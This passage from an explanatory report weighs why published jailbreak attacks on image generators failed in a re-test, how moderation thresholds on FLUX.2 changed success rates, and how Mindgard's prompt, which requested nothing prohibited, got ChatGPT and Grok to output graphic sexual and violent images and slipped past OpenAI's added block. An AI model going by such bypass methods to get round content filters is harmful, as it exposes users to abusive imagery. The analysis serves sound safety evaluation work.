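Weak judges explain much of the drop for FGPI and RPG-RT. The researchers had two judges score the same pictures, so only the judging could have caused the difference. But the RPG-RT figures exaggerate it, because the first is a share of prompts and the second is a share of attempts. The three successful pictures came from one to three of the 33 prompts, so 3% to 9% of prompts succeeded within 30 attempts each, which is still far below 52%. The re-test of FGPI is also weak evidence about its published rate, because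 the researchers did not run it on DALL·E 3.

PGJ, SneakyPrompt and MACPrompt failed even by their own success criteria, so a stricter judge cannot explain the failures. OpenAI may have improved DALL·E 3's filters since the attacks came out, or blocked prompts that had become known. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that providers often patch prompts that used to work, but they could not run the attacks on older versions of the service, so patching is a plausible but untested explanation.

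The researchers may also have reproduced the attacks imperfectly. FGPI had no published code, so they rebuilt it from its description. For PGJ, they used different starting prompts and replaced GPT-4 with another language model, because GPT-4 now refuses to rewrite such requests. Their version of PGJ succeeded for 96% of prompts on SDXL, close to the published 100%. This is only weak evidence that the copy was faithful, because other attacks did just as well on SDXL in the original study.

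The best evidence for layered defences comes from a controlled experiment on an open model, FLUX.2. The researchers kept the generator the same and changed only the score at which OpenAI's moderation service blocked sexual content. At a permissive threshold of 0.85, their best version of FGPI produced violations in 8.3% of pictures, and another trained attack did so in 13.0%. At a strict threshold of 0.05, both rates fell to zero. A stricter filter can therefore defeat these attacks even if the generator can still draw nudity just as well. But such a low threshold probably also blocks many harmless pictures.

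These explanations can all be true, but their importance differs between attacks. The judge accounts for most of the drop wherever the researchers rescored the same pictures. Changes to the service and differences in the reproduction probably explain the results for the three attacks that scored zero throughout.

PGJ's zero result does not show that visual synonyms fail in general, because the test covered nudity but not violence, a category in which RISE succeeded on every service.

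### A prompt that asked for nothing prohibited

In June 2026, the British security company Mindgard told the BBC that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent pictures. The prompt did not ask for such content or specify a subject. The pictures included a man with a severe head injury, a dead young woman covered in blood and a frightened woman tied up in a bare room, and others contained nudity.

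Mindgard, like White Circle, sells attack testing. It had alerted OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added further safeguards against this type of prompt, but Mindgard reported that small changes to the prompt still produced concerning pictures.

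A month later, Mindgard found that the technique also worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI. Axios reported in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* that the pictures showed nude women and bloody body parts. SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment. Its terms of service warn that suggestive language or certain features can lead to sexual or violent output, but this warning hardly covers a prompt that doesn't request such output. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

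This prompt left the subject to the system, so it does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds in the earlier tests. It contains no explicit request and does not describe a harmless scene that happens to look prohibited. A filter that checks only the user's words therefore has very little to detect, and protection depends on the later checks. ChatGPT titled the picture of the dead woman "Grim crime scene aftermath", so at least one part of the system could describe the content correctly. The reports do not establish whether the monitor detected what these pictures showed and allowed them, or failed to detect it.

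A single incident like this can reveal a gap that a test set misses. Mindgard reported the problem only weeks after OpenAI published its April results, in which 99.1% of the pictures from adversarial prompts were safe or would have been blocked. Both findings can be true, because a fixed set of prompts measures protection only against similar prompts. Incidents also show how severe the worst pictures are, whereas a success rate gives the same weight to a bare breast and a scene that suggests sexual violence. They also show how a company responds. OpenAI had received the warning in May but took further action only after a journalist called.

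An incident does not show how often a prompt works. If Grok produced a prohibited picture in 5% of attempts, someone who tried five times would see only refusals 77% of the time. Axios's refusals and Mindgard's pictures could then both be typical. If the prompt worked half the time, all five attempts would be refused only about 3% of the time. Without a count of attempts, readers can't tell these situations apart, compare Grok with ChatGPT, or judge how much OpenAI's new safeguards helped.

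RISE allows such comparisons because it counts failures as well as successes, but its rates don't measure how many prohibited images people receive, which depends on what they ask for. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with its services. At that scale, one violation per million images would mean about 3,000 a week. OpenAI cautions that its adversarial tests do not represent normal traffic, and neither system card gives a violation rate for ordinary use.
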